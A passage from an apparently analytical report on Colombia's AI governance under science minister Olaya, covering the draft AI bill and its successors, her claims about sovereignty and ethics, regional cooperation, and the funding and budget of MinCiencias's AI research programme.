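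It is also unclear who would check the tool. MinCiencias could classify it as high risk and would coordinate the choice of a supervisor. The superintendence could investigate misuse of applicants' personal data under existing law. The Labour Ministry would check retraining plans if the tool displaced recruiters, but the bill does not require it to check whether the rankings were fair. Later regulations could have named a supervisor. Without one, the company might have faced detailed duties that no authority could fine it for ignoring.

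### The objections

The technology industry objected that compliance would burden small firms most, in a country where few businesses use AI. DANE's 2022 survey found low adoption and worries about cost among firms, which gives the objection some basis. The government replied that the rules were proportionate, since most everyday tools would fall into the lower risk classes and the bill exempts everything below high risk from impact assessments.

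That answers the objection for a shop with a chatbot, but not for a small firm that screens applicants. The bill has no lighter rules for small firms, and its seven criteria for setting penalties do not include the offender's size. The rapporteurs also deleted the tax article, which was meant to help technology reach small and medium-sized firms. Standard assessments prepared by developers would have eased the burden while still protecting applicants.

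Other groups were still trying to influence the text in the spring. On 26 March 2026, ten days after Congress returned, the coordinators of a multi-stakeholder working group on AI regulation sent both committees a joint submission, *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, 2026). The committees could still have amended the bill in the first debate, but they never held one.

Another doubt was whether a ministry that funds research should regulate AI. MinCiencias had never policed companies, and it would have judged the risks of a technology it also promotes. Under Article 7, the authority would also have had to encourage innovation and avoid disproportionate restrictions. Experts quoted by El Cronista welcomed the bill but warned that its success would depend on the state's capacity. The bill made all spending subject to the available budget, and the national policy had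 set aside very little for governance.

The rapporteurs replied that putting technical guidance in one ministry was "not a bureaucratic whim" but a way to keep rules consistent across health, justice, transport and other sectors. This is a good argument for a coordinator. *Regulación inteligente* (Viloria Núñez, 2026) also recommends coordination and technical leadership, with sector authorities keeping their powers. The December text came close to that design, which works where a capable sector regulator exists. The bill was weak in areas such as private hiring, where it had not settled who would regulate.

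### Bill 025 of 2026

Much of the text returned to the new Congress as bill 025 of 2026. Flórez may be its sponsor. *Senador Pedro Flórez radica 17 proyectos*, by Vargas, reports that he filed 17 bills in July, including seven that the previous Congress had left unfinished. Bill 025 had not become law by early October, when Lozano was asking what Colombia would lose by not having an AI law. It will lapse, as its predecessors did, unless it gets a first committee vote by 20 June 2027.

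A competing bill, Senate bill 65 of 2026, would also regulate AI "comprehensively". It was printed in the Gaceta del Congreso (2026) on 11 August.

Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) reported in late August that President De la Espriella's government has AI regulation on its agenda, but that Congress is handling the discussion. Having regulation on the agenda does not commit the government to bill 025 or to making a science ministry the authority. If the government merges MinCiencias with the Education Ministry, Congress would have to decide again who should oversee AI.

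## What Olaya said about sovereignty, ethics and regional cooperation, and what was funded

Olaya defended her AI agenda by arguing that Colombia needed sovereignty over the technology, that human dignity had to come first, and that Latin American countries should work together. Funding came slowly, and by late 2024, about halfway through her term, her ministry's AI programme had awarded grants to just six projects.

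### What she meant by sovereignty

In 2025 Olaya described the AI bill as the first in Latin America with a "sovereign vision" of the technology. *Inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Díaz Malagón, 2025) quotes the remark without defining the term. She could have meant control over data, domestic computing power, local research, Colombian rules or independence from foreign companies. Her other statements and her ministry's spending give some idea of which she meant.

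MinCiencias used the word "sovereignty" mostly about subjects other than AI. In *Principales resultados 2023 y 2024*, its summary of Olaya's first two years, "health sovereignty" covers 42 projects worth 137,920 million pesos, including work to produce vaccines and laboratory reagents in Colombia. The document also uses "food sovereignty" for work on food and peacebuilding with Afro-Colombian communities. In health, at least, sovereignty means that a country can make what it would otherwise have to import.

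Olaya came closest to applying this idea to AI on 25 September 2024, at a hearing of the Senate's Sixth Committee printed in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025). She argued that scientists create algorithms and that understanding how they work requires research, so Colombia needed basic research in AI and MinCiencias should fund it. Her examples were the energy transition and the replacement of coca crops. She said AI could monitor the land and help scientists study soils after more than 40 years of spraying with the herbicide glyphosate, in order to develop biofertilisers. This is a case for local research capacity, although she did not call it sovereignty at the hearing.

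MinTIC emphasised data instead. In August 2024 one of its representatives told business groups that the government's AI strategy covered infrastructure and "sovereignty of data production" (MinTIC, 2024).

At the September hearing, Olaya also announced that the United Arab Emirates would invest US$1 billion in Colombia's first AI data centre, in Barranquilla. That was more than ten times her ministry's annual budget. Five months later, Colombia signed an agreement with the Emirati company G42 for three centres in Santa Marta, so either the project had moved or it was a different one.

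Data centres in Colombia would be subject to Colombian law, which would give the country more control. But if a foreign company finances them and supplies the hardware, Colombia still depends on that company. How much control Colombia gains depends on the contract, especially on who runs the machines and who decides which Colombian researchers can use them. Of the five possible meanings of sovereignty, independence from foreign firms fits Olaya's record least.

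By May 2025, Olaya's emphasis had moved from research and computing to regulation. When she filed the AI bill, she described AI as a source of "economic power, social control and geopolitical competition", according to MinTIC's *Gobierno nacional radicó el proyecto de ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). The shift probably reflects what she was defending, a research budget in 2024 and a bill in 2025, more than a change of mind.

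### Ethics, and who gets to do the research

Senators asked for the ministry's position on AI before it had published one. One of their written questions for an October 2023 hearing, in Gaceta del Congreso's *Acta número 13 de 2023* (2024), was whether MinCiencias had issued any rules to ensure people used AI properly.

At the roadmap launch in February 2024, Olaya said AI could shape the country for the better but needed "solid ethical principles". According to MinCiencias, she named scientific integrity, responsible governance, inclusion in education, and cooperation between universities, industry and society. Few people would disagree with these principles, and they are too general to decide hard cases. She used them to justify a national policy and promised to work closely with the regions on it.

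In 2025 she made a sharper argument for the bill, that if AI is a means of social control, good intentions are not enough and the state needs binding limits. She wanted human dignity at the centre of technological development. Molina, the head of MinTIC, also said that AI must serve human beings, but he put more weight on protecting developers' creativity. In their statements at the filing, neither minister explained which uses would violate human dignity. They left that to the bill, but the July version no longer contained its outright bans.

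Olaya's views on who should do science were more distinctive. MinCiencias reported that when she took office in May 2023, she described science as a right that could contribute to "Total Peace", Petro's policy of negotiating with armed groups. At the hearing in September 2024, she said that young people from Chocó, Magdalena and the Amazon should be able to get doctoral scholarships, and that Buenaventura did not even have faculties of basic science. In her view, research run from a few established universities overlooks both the problems and the knowledge of poorer regions, and the remedy was to train and fund researchers there.

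This is more than a list of principles, because anyone can check it by counting scholarships and grants. MinCiencias counted 262 beneficiaries in a programme called Jóvenes en Ciencia para la Paz (Young People in Science for Peace): 72 in Quibdó, 67 in Tumaco, 62 in Buenaventura and 61 in San Andrés and Providencia. All four places have large Afro-Colombian or Raizal populations.

The ministry's summary has no such breakdown for AI. It lists one AI call for women but none for Afro-Colombian or Indigenous researchers, and it does not give the location of any AI project. Olaya may have had good regional figures for AI, but readers cannot test her promise from the published summary.

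One of her examples was also probably more modest than it sounded. She told senators that young Emberá researchers had recently worked at leading quantum physics centres at Mexico's national university. The ministry's summary describes a one-week trip to Mexico that month by 20 children and young people and seven teachers from Indigenous, Black, Afro-Colombian and Raizal communities. If that was the same trip, it was a good way to interest young people in science but not a research programme.

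The ministry also presented AI ethics in terms of peace and nature. MinCiencias published the agenda for an AI forum that Olaya was due to open, which included an ethics panel on "promoting peace and wellbeing". One panellist ran information technology at the JEP, the court that tries crimes from Colombia's armed conflict. Another session was about using AI to conserve species and manage water.

### Was the bill the first of its kind in Latin America?

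Olaya claimed that the bill was the first in Latin America to propose "ethical, democratic" regulation of AI with a sovereign vision, but two earlier texts make this hard to defend.

Peru passed Law 31814 in July 2023, almost two years before Olaya filed her bill. The law promotes AI and calls for its ethical, transparent and responsible use, with respect for human rights. It is short and left most of the detail to later regulations, so Olaya could fairly have said that it regulated AI less fully than her bill would.

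That statement would not have been true of Brazil, where Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed bill 2338 in May 2023 and the Senate approved it in December 2024. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, names human rights and democratic values among its foundations, and gives people affected by AI decisions the right to an explanation and the right to challenge the result. It was at least as detailed as Olaya's Colombian bill and already further along when she filed hers.

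The government's own announcement of the filing also undermines the claim, since MinTIC named Brazil, Argentina and Chile among the models for the bill. Nor was the bill Colombia's first on AI. In March 2025 Olaya and Molina showed their draft to legislators who had AI bills of their own, and according to a statement quoted by MinTIC (2025), the draft brought together many of those initiatives.

The claim to be "democratic" rested on what Olaya called a "national pact for knowledge" between academics, the state and citizens. The regional dialogues of 2024 reached thousands of people but did not cover which uses of AI the law should restrict.

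The claim is wrong about ethics and democracy. The part about sovereignty can't be tested, because without a definition of "sovereign" nobody can compare the bill with Brazil's on that point. It may have been the first bill that its own minister described as sovereign.

### Regional cooperation

Olaya argued that countries should face global problems together. MinCiencias included climate change, global health and the "fourth industrial revolution" (AI and related technologies) among the aims of its scientific diplomacy. The case for cooperation is particularly strong for AI, because few Latin American countries can afford large computing centres alone and many need systems that work well in Spanish. However, much of the cooperation on AI consisted of meetings and announcements.

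At the roadmap launch, Olaya announced that UNESCO and the European Commission had selected Colombia for a joint project on putting AI ethics into practice. Selection gave the ministry access to outside expertise but did not oblige the government to change any rules. The announcement included no budget or deadline.

MinTIC, not MinCiencias, hosted the main regional meeting on AI, a ministerial summit in Cartagena in August 2024. The participants MinTIC listed included officials from Suriname, Uruguay, the Dominican Republic, and Trinidad and Tobago, the head of Peru's science council, and a researcher from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Venezuela's science minister and the development bank CAF took part in a ministerial round table, according to MinTIC's agenda. The summit produced a Cartagena declaration on AI governance and education, a political statement with no penalty for governments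 that ignored it.

MinCiencias had a larger role in general science diplomacy. Colombia took on the two-year presidency of a regional science body at a meeting with 23 international delegations and about 500 people. The body's working groups covered productive development, the governance of science, regional inequality, and "sectoral and technological agendas". AI had no group of its own, though it could fit under the last one. The ministry also prepared to host CILAC, an open science forum for Latin America and the Caribbean, on San Andrés in December 2024.

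The ministry's list of international partners gives AI as the subject of cooperation with only two countries, Chile and the United Arab Emirates. Chile was a sensible choice, since its national AI centre produces the regional index used in the roadmap, but the list includes no agreement, project or sum of money for it. Brazil is listed under the bioeconomy, the Amazon and food. Olaya told senators about joint work with Brazil in Putumayo that involved Indigenous Inga scientists and satellite monitoring of the land, but this was a bioeconomy project.

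The most concrete international AI commitment of Olaya's term was the signed agreement with G42, an Emirati company. This is understandable, because the Emirates had capital to offer that Colombia's neighbours mostly lacked. But a data centre deal with one company does little to build the shared Latin American capacity that regional cooperation was supposed to bring.

### What ColombIA Inteligente paid for

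ColombIA Inteligente was the ministry's research programme for AI and, later, quantum technologies. The ministry described the programme's calls for proposals as the country's first devoted to either field. It reported a total of 169 projects and 64,160 million pesos, or roughly US$15 million, for 2024 and 2025.

| Call | Subject | Projects | Million pesos | Position in late 2024 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
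| 950 | AI and aeronautics | 6 | 8,960 | Awarded |
| 966 | Quantum technologies and AI | About 13 | 20,000 | Open for applications |
| 963 | Women in AI and quantum technologies | 150 | 35,200 | Paperwork under way for 300 women |
| **Total** | | **169** | **64,160** | |

Only 14 per cent of the money had been awarded, to the six projects in call 950, and the rest was still planned. Those six projects may not all have been about AI, because the call had a separate strand for aeronautics.

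The total also mixes two kinds of project. Call 950 averaged about 1,490 million pesos per project, enough for a research team. Call 963 averaged about 235 million per project, or 117 million per woman, and the ministry lists it under placements and advanced training. So almost nine in ten of the projects were a way to start or advance women's research careers rather than new AI laboratories. This career support was probably the programme's best link to Olaya's ideas about inclusion.

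AI was a small part of the ministry's work, by its own count. The ministry reported 93 projects and 133,836 million pesos for the energy transition, and the health sovereignty projects had about fifteen times as much money as the six awards in call 950. But some AI research came through other programmes. At the September 2024 hearing, Senator Sandra Jaimes credited the ministry with 27 projects in AI, 50 in data analysis and 57 in robotics and connected devices.

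These calls still mattered more for research than the national policy did. Call 966 alone offered nearly twice the 11,160 million pesos that CONPES 4144 later set aside for its whole research line. But the summary covers only money and numbers of projects. It lists no working system, patent or published finding from the six awards, and in late 2024 it was too early to expect many.

### The budget

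Olaya told the Senate in September 2024 that her ministry's budget would rise by 7 per cent in 2025, to 396,000 million pesos. She called it "insufficient" but credited the increase to her team's work.

Whether the budget rises depends on which 2024 figure is used. In October 2023 Senator Soledad Tamayo put the 2024 budget at 397,875 million pesos and called it too low. Against that figure, the 2025 budget would fall by about 0.5 per cent, even before inflation. Olaya's 7 per cent increase implies a 2024 budget of about 370,000 million pesos. She may have been counting from a lower figure after cuts during the year, but she did not explain this at the hearing.

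Her critics expected much worse. Senator Guido Echeverri, who had called the hearing, said the 7 per cent was untrue, because the government was about to impose an underfunded national budget by decree and would have to cut it. Jennifer Pedraza, a member of the House, predicted a cut of 25 per cent. Esteban Quintero, an opposition senator, predicted a cut of 40 per cent, to about 300,000 million pesos, the lowest in 21 years. They cannot all have been using the same baseline. Pedraza put the ministry's share of the national budget at 0.14 per cent in 2023, 0.11 per cent in 2024 and 0.06 per cent in 2025.

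The ministry was also slow to spend its money. According to Quintero, it had committed 72 per cent of its 2024 budget by the end of August but paid out only 48.4 per cent. He admitted that this was not bad compared with other ministries.

Colombia also reserves a share of its oil and mining royalties for science. Critics said Olaya relied too much on this money when she defended her budget. Pedraza said that officials had approved only 14 per cent of the 2.9 trillion pesos available for 2023 and 2024, with three months left. Diego Torres, a nuclear physicist at the Universidad Nacional, said that a quantum mechanics project did not get royalty money because it needed a governor's signature. Royalties could have paid for far more AI research than the ministry's own budget, but a system built around regional governments is poorly suited to work whose benefits are distant and hard to tie to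 a particular region.

### The objections, and her answers

Torres also objected that the ministry was doing the jobs of the Education Ministry and MinTIC, and had moved into AI while basic science in Colombia had almost no support. Olaya replied that the two ministries worked well together and that AI depends on basic research. She was right about AI, and a science ministry is the natural place to fund that research. But her reply did not address his complaint about physics and other fields, and six awards were a weak defence of the ministry's record in AI.

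Luis Antonio Orozco, of the Universidad Externado, thought the ministry should concentrate its small budget on laboratories and researchers with a record of discoveries. He said that taking science to the regions was worthwhile but belonged with education. Olaya answered that nobody has the sole authority to speak for science, and that researchers in Quibdó and the Amazon are part of the scientific community too.

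The ministry had too little money both to back the strongest existing teams, which would probably produce better AI research sooner, and to build new ones in places that had never had any. Olaya's choice to build new teams is defensible as a long-term investment, but only if the funding lasts long enough for the new researchers to establish themselves.

The hearing made little progress on this question. The day before, the committee had refused to hear Olaya's vice-minister in her place while she was ill. Olaya called the refusal and some of Echeverri's remarks about her ministry racist, sexist and classist. Echeverri replied that the whole committee had made the decision and that Olaya had not answered its questions. Álex Flórez, a senator from the government's own side, said that her accusations had drowned out her arguments about science. Jaimes defended Olaya, saying that senators treat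 female ministers more harshly than male ones, and Quintero praised her record of attending hearings.

Relations with researchers were still an issue when she left. President De la Espriella gave her successor the task of regaining researchers' trust, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Claudia Benavides Salazar será la ministra de Ciencia del nuevo gobierno* (2026). De la Espriella had political reasons to criticise Petro's government, but Echeverri had made the same complaint two years earlier. Fernández Niño (2026) spreads the blame more widely in *Un ministerio que todavía nos debe una visión completa de la ciencia*, arguing that the ministry has changed its approach from one government to the next and has never had a complete vision of science.
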